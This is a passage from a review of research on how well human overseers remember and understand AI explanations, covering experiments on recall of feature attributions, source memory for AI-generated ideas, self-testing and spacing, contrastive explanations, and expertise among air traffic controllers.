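| Subglobal | 10 | $48.5k |
| Incremental | 8 | $53.8k |
| Local | 5 per house, or 150 for 30 houses | $32.4k |

The count for the incremental explanation comes from the study's tutorial screens, where large houses had a different adjustment and different factors for living area and age, while a bathroom added $25k to any house. Users of the subglobal and incremental explanations also had to remember the boundary between typical and large houses.

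Local explanations matched the AI most closely, but people who generalise from them can be badly wrong. For one 66-year-old house, for example, the local explanation showed the price falling by $7.1k for each step up in building quality.

### What people remembered about the houses

The 160 participants, from an online panel, each received one type of explanation and worked through 30 houses. They estimated the AI's price for each house, first without the explanation and then with it. At the end they had to supply the factors themselves for houses in general, typical houses and large houses.

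The researchers expected the global group to remember best because it had only five numbers to learn, but for most factors, recall did not differ significantly between the groups. The exception was the adjustment, where the incremental group's average error was $456k (± $185k) smaller than that of the global and local groups. Its error was also slightly smaller than the subglobal group's, but not significantly.

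Since an error can't be less than zero, the global and local groups must have been wrong by at least $456k on average, on a number whose true value was about −$1 million. A mistake in the adjustment changes the estimated price by the same amount, and the average house cost $590k. The global group saw the same adjustment for all 30 houses, so repetition alone was not enough to make them remember it. The incremental and subglobal groups saw the adjustment change between typical and large houses, which may have given them a reason to notice it.

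Part of the gap may come from the test itself. Everyone had to give separate answers for typical and large houses, although the global explanation makes no such distinction and the local group had never seen general factors. It is also unclear which numbers the researchers scored each group against. The paper lists −$697k as the true adjustment for typical houses, which matches the subglobal explanation, but the incremental explanation showed −$917k.

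Participants could also enter trial factors on the screen and see the resulting price. Someone who had forgotten a factor could work backwards from the prices they remembered, so the test mixed recall with reconstruction.

People estimated the AI's price much less accurately once the explanation was out of view. The subglobal, incremental and local groups missed it by $66.0k on average with the explanation and by $172.6k without it, which is more than a quarter of the average house price. The global group did worse both with the explanation ($145.1k) and without it ($270.1k), so its explanation, which was easy to memorise but inaccurate, left people with little they could use.

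For large houses, the paper gives $104.6k both as the average error of the incremental and subglobal groups without the explanation and as the amount by which they beat the other groups, whose error was $292.8k. These can't both be right, because beating the other groups by $104.6k would put their error at $188.2k. The $104.6k is probably the difference between the groups. People generally did worse on large houses than on typical ones, so an error of $104.6k there would be hard to reconcile with an average of $172.6k across all houses.

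The incremental explanation's one clear advantage over the subglobal explanation, its closest rival, was speed. People who had learned from incremental or global explanations took 46.8 seconds to estimate a price unaided, against 55.7 seconds for the other two groups. In the main experiment, people recalled ten numbers about as well as eight, which did not support one student's comment in a small earlier study that the incremental version would be easier to remember "because there are fewer numbers".

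Participants' helpfulness ratings did not differ significantly between the four types either. They found all four somewhat helpful (0.84 on a scale from −3 to +3).

These results describe people who were already good at reading the explanations. Another 336 candidates, about two-thirds of those who tried, failed the screening questions, in which they had to read figures from the table and work out a price. An employer could train overseers until they passed, but the study doesn't show how much they would remember after training. Everyone also saw 30 real predictions, which probably account for some of what people could still do unaided, but the study had no group without explanations to show how much.

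### What replaces the missing explanation

Bin Rawshan and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud about wines. Once the feature attributions they had seen were gone, the students tried to remember how strongly an attribute had counted. One recalled that a pH of 3.9 had been "very negative" and judged that a middling pH would count less. Another reasoned that low vinegar taint pushed towards one label and low pH towards the other, and added up the two effects. The recordings suggest that people remember directions and rough strengths, which is closer to gist memory than to memory for exact numbers.

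People also can't remember explanations they never read. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), researchers placed an attention check inside some of the AI's explanations, and 87 per cent of the people who saw it failed. The researchers concluded that they had hidden the check too well. But in every one of these cases the AI agreed with the participant's initial answer, and the researchers ask whether people read closely only when the AI disagrees with them. If so, overseers would remember their disagreements with a system fairly well but little about cases where both made the same mistake.

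### Fear and happiness

Overseers may have to read explanations when something has just gone wrong, so it would be useful to know whether emotion affects what they remember. *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* describes an experiment with 24 students at Bielefeld University. Fifteen spent five minutes reliving a frightening event and nine a happy one. A virtual robot called Flobi then estimated each student's willingness to take risks from their earlier answers to ten questions, and explained whether each answer had raised or lowered the estimate. For instance, it told some students that they were probably less willing to take risks because their politics leaned left.

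The two groups recalled about the same number of features (p = 0.69). This is weak evidence that emotion has no effect, because with so few people only a large difference would have shown up. The study also had no neutral group, and the frightening memories may not have frightened people much, since the fear group's median rating of how pleasant they felt was about 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Recall depended more on the feature. People were more likely to name gender, current health and political orientation than the researchers' baseline feature. Taken at face value, the statistical model implies about a one in two chance of recalling gender and a one in twenty chance of recalling the baseline feature. The researchers suggest that some feature names were too long to remember easily. An overseer might likewise remember a factor because its name is short and familiar, regardless of how much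 it affected the decision.

Software tracked the students' faces for sudden bursts of emotional arousal during the explanation. These bursts did not predict whether a student could name a feature later, but each was associated with about one-third lower odds of remembering whether the feature had raised or lowered the estimate. An overseer in the same position could correctly tell a colleague which factor the system had mentioned but get its direction wrong.

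The best-known result came from a programming error that made Flobi explain one feature, the student's attitude towards the future, wrongly to most participants. When the researchers later asked whether this feature had raised or lowered the estimate, 80 per cent of the fear group (12 of 15) gave Flobi's wrong answer, compared with 44 per cent of the happy group (4 of 9). If emotion made no difference, a gap this large would arise about one time in ten.

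The question was about the system's estimate, so the 80 per cent may reflect accurate memory of Flobi's wrong explanation, not just gullibility. The researchers suggest that the happy students better remembered their own earlier answers, which contradicted that explanation. An overseer needs to remember both, because reporting the error means knowing the reason the system gave and why it was wrong.

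Some students said aloud that an explanation was wrong. The happy group later recalled almost twice as many of the features they had objected to, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper gives the p-value as 1.22, which is impossible and presumably a typo for 0.122.

### Remembering the case

An explanation can also affect how well people remember the case it explains. Göbel, Niessen and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for justified trust in human-AI collaboration*, studied an assistant that suggests which files to delete. Students archived 36 theses for an imaginary university library. The assistant interrupted them 12 times to propose deleting a thesis and gave a reason six times, such as that a newer version existed.

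Afterwards the students saw the 12 titles mixed with 12 slightly altered ones, such as "egoism and loneliness" in place of "narcissism and loneliness", and picked out the ones they had worked with. The altered titles made this recognition test hard.

In the first experiment, with 61 students, giving a reason cut the odds of recognising the title by almost 90 per cent. The researchers had thought this might happen, since someone who learns that a file is useless is free to forget it. But in two later experiments, with 33 and 73 students, giving a reason raised the odds of recognition by about 58 and 43 per cent.

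Only students in the later experiments could open the list of files and check the assistant's claim, and they did so in about 70 per cent of cases. Checking might have made the titles more memorable. In the third experiment, however, students checked explained proposals less often than unexplained ones but still recognised the explained proposals' titles better, so checking can't be the only cause. The wording of the reasons also changed between experiments.

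Göbel and colleagues found no clear evidence that deleting a file helps people forget it, or that explaining a decision helps people remember the case. They did not ask the students to recall the reasons for a decision, which an overseer would need to remember when a colleague asks why a file is gone.

### Does a larger working memory help?

People who can hold more in working memory might take in more of an explanation. Liebherr, Gößwein and colleagues (2025), in *Working memory and the need for explainable AI*, measured the working memory capacity of 215 adults. Participants saw three to six numbers appear one at a time in a grid of nine boxes, then had to say which number had been in which box. They also read three short stories, about AI that detects skin cancer, selects social media posts or sets the price of car insurance, and rated from 0 to 10 how important it was to understand the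 AI's decisions.

The researchers expected people with more capacity to want explanations more, because they could more easily make the effort. They found almost no relationship, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.01. How much people wanted explanations depended instead on the subject, with average ratings of 7.3 for skin cancer, 7.6 for insurance and 6.2 for social media.

Liebherr and colleagues suggest that their participants generally had enough capacity to understand explanations from an AI system, but no participant saw one, so the study can't show whether capacity affects how well people understand or remember explanations. The researchers also excluded 22 of the original 237 people because their data were missing or their memory scores were outliers. Removing extreme scores makes any relationship harder to detect.

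Earlier research on automated systems gives a reason to keep studying working memory. Liebherr and colleagues cite a finding that people with less working memory trusted automation more, perhaps because they had to rely on it more. If the same is true of overseers, those with less working memory would keep less of the explanation in mind and also be less inclined to doubt it.

### Whose idea was it?

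Overseers also have to remember where a piece of information came from. Psychologists call this source memory and distinguish it from memory for the information itself. A reason for refusing a loan, for example, carries different weight depending on whether the system gave it or the overseer thought of it while reading.

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested 184 adults from an online panel, most of whom used AI at least several times a week. Each participant came up with five ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. For half of the ideas and half of the sentences, they had to use a chatbot and paste in its text.

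About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it and, if so, whether the idea and the sentence were their own or made with AI. The table gives the estimated chance of a correct answer.

| Idea | Sentence | Remembered working on it | Right about who had the idea | Right about who wrote the sentence |
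|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 98% | 92% | 92% |
| With AI | Own | 97% | 38% | 79% |
| Own | With AI | 95% | 64% | 80% |
| With AI | With AI | 88% | 79% | 89% |

People were worst at identifying the source of an idea when it came from the chatbot and they had written a sentence about it. They were right 38 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent, so they usually claimed the chatbot's idea as their own. Writing the sentence probably made the idea feel like theirs. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 for these ideas, and was less than one point higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

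Participants also wrongly remembered working on 39 per cent of the new sentences about a familiar problem, compared with 18 per cent of those about a problem they had not worked on. The new sentences about familiar problems contained invented product names, which should have made them easy to reject. Relying on gist would produce this kind of error.

The scores for sentences may overstate how well people remembered who wrote them. More than half of the participants said they used clues such as tone, grammar or length to decide who wrote a text. According to a statistical model that separates memory from guessing, people remembered the source of an estimated 62 per cent of the sentences they recognised, but only 39 per cent of the ideas.

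The participants were producing ideas rather than supervising a system, and they had no access to their chat history. Fewer than one in ten guessed that the second session would test their memory. Still, an overseer who summarises a system's explanation in a report does something similar to writing a sentence about the chatbot's idea. A week later, that overseer might sincerely describe the system's reason as their own judgement, and an investigator would then count one source of evidence as two. The researchers recommend keeping a record of who contributed what, because people don't remember this reliably.

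### Tests after days or weeks

No published experiment appears to have asked people to recall an AI system's explanation days or weeks after they read it. In the closest one, Narayan's *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2025), people were taught how two simulated robots choose their routes. One robot delivers a package across a small grid, gaining points for passing recharge stations and losing them for crossing mud. Participants learned these preferences by watching the robot move, then predicted its route on new grids, right after the lesson and again later.

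Narayan concludes that correcting examples of wrong behaviour and putting one's reasoning into words helped people retain what they had learned. The evidence is thin, because the groups' score changes did not differ significantly. The later test also measured sustained understanding. Participants had to predict what the robot would do, not describe what they had seen, so someone could pass without remembering any of the demonstrations.

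Other delayed tests measure what people learn from AI about the world, not about the AI. *Althea* (2026) tested a fact-checking assistant on 961 people. Two versions, one of which left more of the checking to the user, made people much better at judging claims while they were using it. Ten days later, working without the assistant, they had not kept the benefit. The researchers suggest that practising without help is more likely to lead to lasting improvement.

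*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites a month-long study in which conversations with an AI improved people's judgements at the time, but their unaided accuracy on new claims fell. That study had no comparison group, so the fall may have had other causes. The paper proposes testing people months after practice, on new claims and without an assistant, but its own results come from a simulation.

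If these findings carry over to oversight, a person who judges well with an explanation on screen may be no better at judging a week later without one. The findings don't show how much of the explanation the person would remember, and someone can recall a reason accurately without being able to apply it to a new case.

Measuring recall after a delay is not especially hard. *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform* (2025) tested students on teaching material immediately and again three to seven days later. Students who used an ordinary digital textbook scored 68 per cent at first and 67 per cent later. The immediate test had 12 points and the later one only six, so the similar scores don't prove that the students forgot nothing. The same design would work for AI explanations if the two tests were equally hard.

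Some designers are already building systems that account for forgetting. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes a robot that shortens its explanation when the user has heard about the topic before, and should shorten it more after a week than after a month. The tests used simulated user questions, so they checked whether the robot adjusted its explanations as intended, not whether people had forgotten anything. An overseer who gets the short version after a week relies on the designers' judgment of how fast people forget, and no published study appears to have measured how fast people forget AI explanations.

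## How the way of studying an explanation changes recall

How well people remember an explanation depends partly on what they do while studying it, and seeing it often is not enough. In the house price experiment, people who saw the same adjustment 30 times still misremembered it badly. The table lists six things an overseer could do with a message saying that a drone has met mist and is flying lower.

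| Method | What the overseer does |
|---|---|
| Reading passively | Reads the message and goes back to the map |
| Deciding first | Watches the video and decides what the drone should do before seeing the AI's choice |
| Contrasting with a likely mistake | Reads why the drone descended instead of turning back, as many people would have expected |
| Explaining to oneself | Works out why mist calls for flying lower |
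| Testing oneself | Hides the message and says from memory what the drone did and why |
| Spacing reviews | Repeats that test an hour later and again the next morning |

No published study appears to have compared these methods among people who oversee AI. The evidence on deciding first and on contrasts comes mainly from people who used AI advice about food and exercise. The evidence on the other methods comes mostly from students who learned texts and facts without AI.

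### Learning from advice about meals

Incidental learning is learning as a by-product of another task. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether people learn this way when they take advice from an AI. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more of a nutrient such as fat or protein. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat. Every fact came up in three questions about different meals, and participants had help only on the second.

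The researchers scored learning as the share of the possible improvement that people achieved:

learning = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

Someone whose test score rises from 50 to 75 per cent has closed half the gap to a perfect score, so their learning score is 0.5. If their test score falls, the formula instead divides the change by their initial test score.

The AI's help took a different form in each experiment. For comparison, participants learned some facts without AI. For some of these facts, they found out only whether their answer was right. For others, they also read an explanation with the same wording as the AI's. The table gives the average learning scores.

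| Experiment | How the AI helped | With the AI | Told only right or wrong | Told right or wrong, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (251 people) | Recommendation and explanation before the person answered | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| 2 (268 people) | Recommendation and explanation after the person's first answer | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| 3 (221 people) | Explanation without a recommendation | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

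People gave better answers with the AI's help in all three experiments, but they learned from it only in the third, where they had to work out for themselves which meal the explanation supported. People who decided first and then saw the recommendation and explanation learned no more than people who found out only whether they were right. A repeat of the third experiment gave the same result, although the paper gives the number of participants as 270 in some places and 300 in others.

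Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who saw a recommendation accepted or rejected it without combining the explanation with what they knew. The wording of the explanation can't account for the difference, because the same words taught people well when they were also told whether their own answer was right. The source of the explanation might account for it, since people may have paid more attention to feedback on a test than to optional advice from a machine.

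The learning scores are rough, since each person saw only eight facts across the three conditions. People answered the final question within minutes, the AI was always right, and the explanations were about food rather than how the AI worked. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from the explanation alone (0.388) than people who don't (0.255).

An overseer usually has to check an action the AI has already chosen, so the display has to show that action at some point. It could show the explanation first, ask the overseer to predict what the AI chose, and then reveal the action. Nobody has tested whether this would help overseers remember the reason for the action.

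### Contrasting with a likely mistake

An explanation that accompanies a recommendation can also teach if it addresses the mistake the reader is likely to make. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. They asked 628 American adults from an online panel to choose the best of seven exercises for invented people. One was Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Many people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI recommended pilates.

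An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates. A contrastive one said that resistance training may build muscle better but that pilates does more for flexibility. To write it, the system had to predict the reader's likely choice, which it did with a model trained on other people's unaided answers. It then compared the two exercises on each goal and preference:

difference = weighted score of the AI's choice − weighted score of the likely human choice

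The weights came from an exercise expert's judgements. For Natalie, the difference is positive for flexibility and negative for muscle. A language model turned these results into sentences.

Participants answered five questions alone, practised on 14 with one kind of help, and then answered five more alone. The table gives the average score on the last five, adjusted for how well people did at the start. Guessing would give about 14 per cent.

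| Help during practice | Score afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| Contrast with the choice many people would make | 47% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, made first | 43% |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| No AI | 32% |

The gap between 47 and 39 per cent was statistically significant, but over five questions it is less than half a question per person. The gap between the predicted and the random contrast could be due to chance. The researchers removed people with AI help who scored below 20 per cent but apparently did not do the same in the group without AI, so that group's disadvantage may look larger than it was. People's sense of their own competence was unrelated to how much they learned.

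Contrasts did not make people better at catching the AI's errors. The AI was wrong on four of the 14 practice questions, and people accepted about 58 per cent of its wrong suggestions with either kind of explanation. On those four questions, the AI recommended the exercise that people were most likely to choose by mistake, and the contrast compared it with an even worse one. An overseer could learn a lot from such explanations and still miss errors that they and the AI share.

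Deciding first brought no clear gain in learning in either study. Memory research on guessing before study is mixed. *Retrieval-based learning* (Karpicke, 2025), a review of research on learning by recall, describes experiments in which people guessed the second word of a pair, such as "tide" and "beach", before seeing it. They nearly always guessed wrong, but they remembered the pair better. *When Pretesting Fails to Enhance Learning* (Hausman and Rhodes, 2018) concluded that guessing first does little for conceptual information, which is closer to what an AI explanation contains. Deciding first may still help people avoid following wrong recommendations. Gajos and Mamykina cite earlier work that found this effect, although their exercise experiment did not.

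### A theory of what checking teaches

*Verification Learning Theory* (October 2026) proposes an explanation for why people learn so little from correct advice. It concerns people who practise judging claims with an AI assistant and then read a correct explanation from another source. Its main idea is that people learn by checking the evidence themselves, and that they learn the same amount from a check whatever prompted it.

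For example, an assistant gives the verdict "insufficient evidence" on a claim that a sports drink helps adults who rarely exercise, because the only trial studied trained athletes. A person who copies the verdict hasn't checked anything, but one who asks whether the trial studied the right people has, even if they get the answer wrong. Some questions require a check because the verdict doesn't contain the answer, such as which change to the trial would alter the verdict.

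When the question doesn't force a check, the theory assumes that people check less the more they trust the assistant. Their trust combines what they were told with what they have seen:

perceived reliability = (k × stated reliability + number of right verdicts seen) ÷ (k + number of verdicts seen)

Here k is the number of verdicts that the statement counts as for the person. If someone hears that the assistant is right 80 per cent of the time, counts this as 10 verdicts and then sees 30 correct verdicts, perceived reliability rises to (8 + 30) ÷ 40, or 95 per cent. A warning therefore has less effect as the person sees the assistant perform well.

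This leads to the prediction that telling people an assistant sometimes errs should improve their unaided judgement months later, even if it makes no mistakes while they practise. The benefit should disappear when the questions already force people to check. The table separates what researchers have tested from what is still theory.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| People check an automated aid more after seeing it fail than after only hearing that it can | Tested, in earlier research on automation |
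| Students who practised maths with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam than students who practised without one | Tested in a randomised experiment |
| Each check teaches the same amount, whatever prompted it | Assumption, not tested |
| A warning about errors improves unaided judgement months later | Prediction, not tested |
| The warning adds 2.4 percentage points to accuracy after 90 days | Result of a simulation, with no human participants |

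The 2.4-point figure is the median over 1,000 sets of assumed values. In the same simulation, questions that forced a check added 5.8 points, and an assistant that really made errors added 3.6. The assumptions determine the direction of these gains, so the simulation can't confirm them.

The closest alternative account is that doubt also makes people check more thoroughly or read the correction more carefully. The two accounts predict different results only when everyone has to check, whether or not they have doubts. In the simulation of that case, doubt that doubled the value of every check and explanation added only 0.9 points. By the paper's calculation, an experiment would need about 530 people per group just to rule out a difference of two points.

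The theory also does not cover everyday oversight, because it assumes that people get a correct explanation from another source after every claim. An overseer who approves a drone's decision may never find out whether it was right. Overseers might get such feedback in training, or if their employers planted known errors among the real cases and explained them afterwards.

### How memories gain and lose strength

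To model forgetting, the theory adapts a formula from ACT-R, a general computer model of human thinking. In its standard form, the formula gives the strength, or activation, of a memory:

B = ln(sum of t^−0.5)

Each encounter with the information contributes 1/√t, where t is the time since that encounter. The simulation of how people read importance scores uses the same rate of forgetting. The table applies the formula to an invented overseer, with t in hours.

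| When the overseer met the explanation | Sum of contributions | B |
|---|---|---|
| Once, 100 hours ago | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| Four times, all about 100 hours ago | 0.4 | −0.92 |
| 100, 64, 25 and 4 hours ago | 0.1 + 0.125 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.925 | −0.08 |

The negative sign means only that the sum is below 1. Measuring time in minutes would shift all three values by the same amount, so only the differences between them matter. More than half of the strength in the last row comes from the encounter four hours ago.

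A second formula converts strength into the chance of remembering:

chance of recall = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(B − τ)/s))

Here τ is the strength at which the chance of recall is 50 per cent, and s sets how gradually that chance changes around τ. With τ = −1 and s = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, the overseer would recall the explanation 7 per cent of the time after the single reading and 86 per cent of the time after the four encounters in the last row.

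The standard formula does not explain why spreading reviews out should help. Suppose two overseers each see an explanation four times, one in a single sitting and the other at the intervals in the last row. If both take a test 100 hours after their last encounter, the formula gives the memory from the single sitting a slightly higher strength (−0.92 against −1.07). *Verification Learning Theory* therefore uses a variant in which the strength added by a new encounter fades faster if the memory is still strong at the time, so rereading an explanation while it is fresh adds little lasting strength.

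The theory's other change is to count an encounter fully only if the person made a check. If reading without checking counts for a tenth as much (an invented figure), the four encounters in the last row add up to 0.0925, which gives a strength of −2.38, slightly below that of one checked encounter 100 hours ago. No published study appears to have fitted either version of the formula to people's memory for AI explanations, so the numbers are only an illustration of the model, not forecasts for overseers.

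### Testing oneself and spacing reviews

There is much stronger evidence for the benefit of recalling something from memory, although it comes from experiments without AI. In one experiment that Karpicke describes, students learned a short text in four equal periods. One group read it in all four, another read it three times and then wrote down what they remembered, and a third read it once and then wrote down what they remembered three times. The students who recalled the text got no corrections and did not see it again afterwards.

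Five minutes after studying a text, students who had spent more time reading it remembered more. A week later, those who had recalled it three times remembered the most, even though rereading showed students the whole text each time and recall brought back only what they could remember.

This reversal matters for AI explanations because researchers have nearly always tested memory for them within the same session. A method that makes an explanation easy to reread could lead to better recall than other methods in such a test but worse recall a week later. At the end of a shift, an overseer could self-test by writing down what each drone did and why before opening the log.

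Repeated recall can also slow forgetting over longer periods. In 1937, the psychologist Hanawalt had people redraw line figures at intervals of up to two months. People who drew them only once did worse after longer delays, while people who redrew them at every interval forgot little or nothing. The experiment had no group that looked at the figures again without drawing them, so some of the benefit might have come from renewed contact with the figures.

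*The Potential Benefits of Truth Checking as a Learning Activity* (Arcos, Hausman and Storm, 2023) lists spacing and self-testing among the strategies that research has shown to improve learning across a range of materials. An overseer can easily combine the two by testing themselves again after a gap. Overseers see too many explanations during a shift to review them all, so they would have to choose the ones most likely to matter later.

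Self-testing is weaker when a person has to connect several facts. *Some Assembly Required* compared it with self-explanation, in which people explain the material to themselves as they study, in an experiment with 254 people. Self-testing led to better memory for individual facts but worse scores on questions that required inferences. A second experiment with 68 people and a delay of at least 24 hours produced the same pattern. An overseer who has only practised recalling "drone two descended because of mist" may remember it well without realising that drone two will finish its search late.

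### Explaining to oneself

Self-explanation can be as simple as pausing while reading to ask why something might be true. Arcos and colleagues cite a study in which students who read a textbook chapter once, pausing in this way, understood it better than students who read it twice.

Better understanding does not always last. In *Prompted Self-Explanations Improve Learning in Statistics but Not Retention*, Ryan and Koppenhofer taught students which statistical test suits which kind of experiment. All studied eight examples. Half had to explain why each statistical test was the right one, and the others restated what they had just read. The students took a test before the lesson and another straight after it, and 199 of the 364 returned for a third a semester later.

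Among those 199, the self-explainers improved by 36 percentage points during the lesson and the others by 18. By the third test, the self-explainers had lost 33 points and the others 15, so both groups kept a gain of only about three points. The difference between the groups was less than two points and not statistically significant. The lesson lasted about an hour and nobody reviewed the material afterwards, so the result doesn't show whether the gains from self-explanation would last with spaced practice.

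Other studies have found longer-lasting benefits. Ryan and Koppenhofer cite one in which pilots who explained to themselves the reasons for safety procedures followed them better a week later than pilots who did not. The pilots' task is closer to an overseer's work than a statistics lesson is, but the study measured whether they followed the procedures, not whether they could recall the reasons.

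Self-explanation also seems to do little for memory of isolated facts. *No Causal Self-Explanation Effect for Factual Knowledge* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 208 participants learned invented facts by explaining them to themselves or by rereading them. Self-explanation did not improve memory either immediately or after two weeks, and participants in both groups forgot a lot in between. People who drew more correct inferences while explaining scored higher, but those who paraphrased more did not. The link with inferences may exist only because people with better memories or more interest in the task drew more of them.

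For AI explanations, the benefit may therefore depend on whether there is anything to infer. A reader can work out why mist makes a drone descend, but can't infer that a feature attribution gave income a value of −0.15.

Explaining something wrong to oneself can also do harm. Ryan and Koppenhofer cite a study in which children who explained their own predictions, which were often wrong, ended up worse at basing claims on evidence than children who had not explained. An overseer who works out why a faulty decision makes sense might likewise become more convinced by it. Explaining both why the answer is right and why an alternative is wrong avoids part of this problem, because the overseer may notice that the alternative is better.

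### Reading a summary before or after the full text

Overseers often get a long record of what an AI did and a short summary, and have to choose which to read first. In their master's thesis, *The Product Manager and the AI Buffer*, Profeti and Pinzauti tested the effect of this order on 36 Chinese-speaking adults. Each read three articles of about 1,300 words on subjects such as gene editing. Twenty-four could also read an AI-written summary of each article, before reading one article, during another and after the third. The other 12 had no summaries.

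After each article, participants wrote down what they remembered and then answered 14 multiple-choice questions. People with summaries got 59.8 per cent right, against 51.0 per cent for people without. But free recall was almost the same, at 5.54 out of 10 with summaries and 5.40 without. The summaries seem to have helped recognition but not free recall, although with only 36 people the study could have missed a modest difference in recall.

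People answered 69.9 per cent of the questions correctly when they read the summary first, compared with 53.3 per cent when they could open it while reading the article and 56.2 per cent when they read it last. The advantage came from questions about points the summary covered, and timing made no meaningful difference for the rest of the article. Reading the summary first will probably help an overseer recognise its main points later, but it is unlikely to help with details the summary left out.

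The researchers also planted two false statements in the summary of each article. Half of the people with summaries saw them as a paragraph and half as bullet points. The odds of choosing a planted false statement in the test were about six times as high with bullet points, though the uncertainty ranged from 1.6 to 21.5 times. Profeti and Pinzauti suggest that separate points make it harder to remember whether a statement came from the summary or the article. Every test came shortly after reading, so the study doesn't show whether people would still believe the false statements a week later.

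## How expertise changes what overseers understand

Two people can learn different things from the same explanation because they start with different knowledge. An overseer can draw on task knowledge, AI knowledge and system familiarity. Task knowledge is knowledge of the work itself, such as how to keep aircraft apart. AI knowledge is a general grasp of how AI systems learn and fail. System familiarity comes from experience with one particular system. A radiologist who has used the same diagnostic tool for two years may know medicine and that tool very well but know almost nothing about AI in general.

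| Kind of knowledge | How it could help | How it could hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Task knowledge | The overseer can check the stated reason against the facts of the case | The overseer may skim an explanation that mostly repeats what they know, and miss the odd part |
| AI knowledge | The overseer knows what an attribution score does and doesn't mean | The overseer may read too much into numbers that look familiar |
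| System familiarity | The overseer recognises a mistake the system has made before | After a long run of right answers, the overseer may stop checking |

All three give a reader something to attach new facts to. A drone pilot can connect "flying lower because of mist" with what they know about cameras and visibility, while a newcomer has to take it as a bare fact.

Researchers often call people experts without saying which kind of knowledge they mean. Many also test explanations on pictures of handwritten digits, a task at which anyone who can read numerals is an expert, even if they know little about AI. The participants most like working overseers were air traffic controllers who tried a new AI tool in a simulator. The others were students, birdwatchers, healthcare practitioners and members of online panels.

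### Air traffic controllers and their students

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 experienced controllers with 10 students in the final stage of training at a French aviation school. The experts had worked as controllers for 15 years on average, and most now taught at the school.

Participants used a program that detects when aircraft are on course to come too close to each other. It tries many changes of route and proposes the one that scores best on safety, distance and number of instructions. One version, called the black box, showed only the proposed routes and instructions. The other added a heat map, with green areas where an aircraft could turn and still stay far enough from other aircraft, and red areas where it could not. With the heat map, a controller could see why the program had not sent a flight the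 other way.

Everyone used both versions while wearing a headset that recorded the brain's electrical activity. The researchers calculated

workload = theta activity at the front of the head ÷ alpha activity towards the back

Theta and alpha are slow brain rhythms. Theta tends to rise and alpha to fall as people work harder. A second index compared alpha activity on the left and right of the forehead. The researchers used it as a sign of acceptance, based on a theory that the left side is more active when a person is drawn to something. The other measures came from questionnaires.

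| Measure | Heat map compared with black box | Students compared with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, from brain activity | Lower (p = 0.034) | No clear difference (p = 0.45) |
| Willingness to use the tool | Higher (p = 0.048) | Higher (p = 0.002) |
| Expected benefit to their work | No clear difference (p = 0.62) | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Acceptance, from brain activity | No clear difference (p = 0.07) | No clear difference (p = 0.09) |

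The effect of the heat map did not differ significantly between the two groups on any measure, but with 21 people, the study could have missed a small or moderate difference.

The evidence for the heat map's benefits is also weaker than the evidence for the gaps between students and experts. The researchers tested four measures, and after a standard correction for running four tests, the two differences between the groups would still be significant but the heat map's two significant results would not. The heat map accounted for under 2 per cent of the variation in the workload index, while about 90 per cent came from differences between individuals in the same group.

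In interviews, the experts ended up favouring the black box. They worried that the heat map would clutter the display and hide critical information, and said the program did not capture all their strategies, such as sharing delays fairly between flights. Students liked the heat map's clarity and were open to both versions. Some controllers, students more than experts, doubted their own solution when the program proposed a different one. Participants generally thought the heat map better suited to training and planning than to live traffic.

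The experts' preference fits earlier research that Cartocci and colleagues cite. In it, controllers found explanations most useful when they had to document a decision or when the AI's advice conflicted with their own judgement. When the AI did what they expected, an explanation was often unnecessary and could add to their workload.

The differences between the experts and the students can't be attributed to task knowledge alone. The experts were 34 to 51 years old and the students 20 to 26, so age and habit could explain the differences equally well. The researchers also did not record how quickly or accurately anyone resolved a conflict, so the study shows who welcomed the tool but not who understood it or would have noticed a bad proposal.

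### What a background in AI changes

People who know about AI interpret its output differently from people who don't. One earlier study found that business analysts used a system's accuracy score to judge whether the system was good or bad, while data scientists wanted to know which kinds of error lay behind the score. That knowledge should help an overseer, but it also leads to mistakes of its own.

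Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, showed videos of three robots to 96 students on an AI course and 83 people from an online panel who had no knowledge of AI or programming. The robots had to cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded explorers. All three followed the same program and made identical moves, sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing. They differed only in what appeared beside them:

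- The first robot gave a reason for each move in plain language.
- The second only announced the move, as in "I will move right."
- The third displayed a row of unlabelled numbers.

The numbers were the program's estimates of how much future reward each move would bring. The program always picks the move with the highest number, but the numbers don't show why one move scores higher than another. Participants then ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and how understandable their explanations were, and gave written reasons for their rankings.

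Both groups ranked the robot that gave reasons highest overall but disagreed about the other two. The AI students had about twice the panel's odds of giving the number robot a higher ranking. They found it harder to understand than the robot that announced its moves, yet judged it more intelligent. The panel preferred the announcing robot on every quality except intelligence, where they had no clear preference.

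Each group trusted the numbers for a different reason. Some panel members took their own confusion as a sign of intelligence in the robot, and one wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." The AI students tended to assume that numbers implied a logical method, and many believed they could use them to find faults, even when they couldn't say what the numbers stood for. A small minority worked out that the robot chose the move with the highest value.

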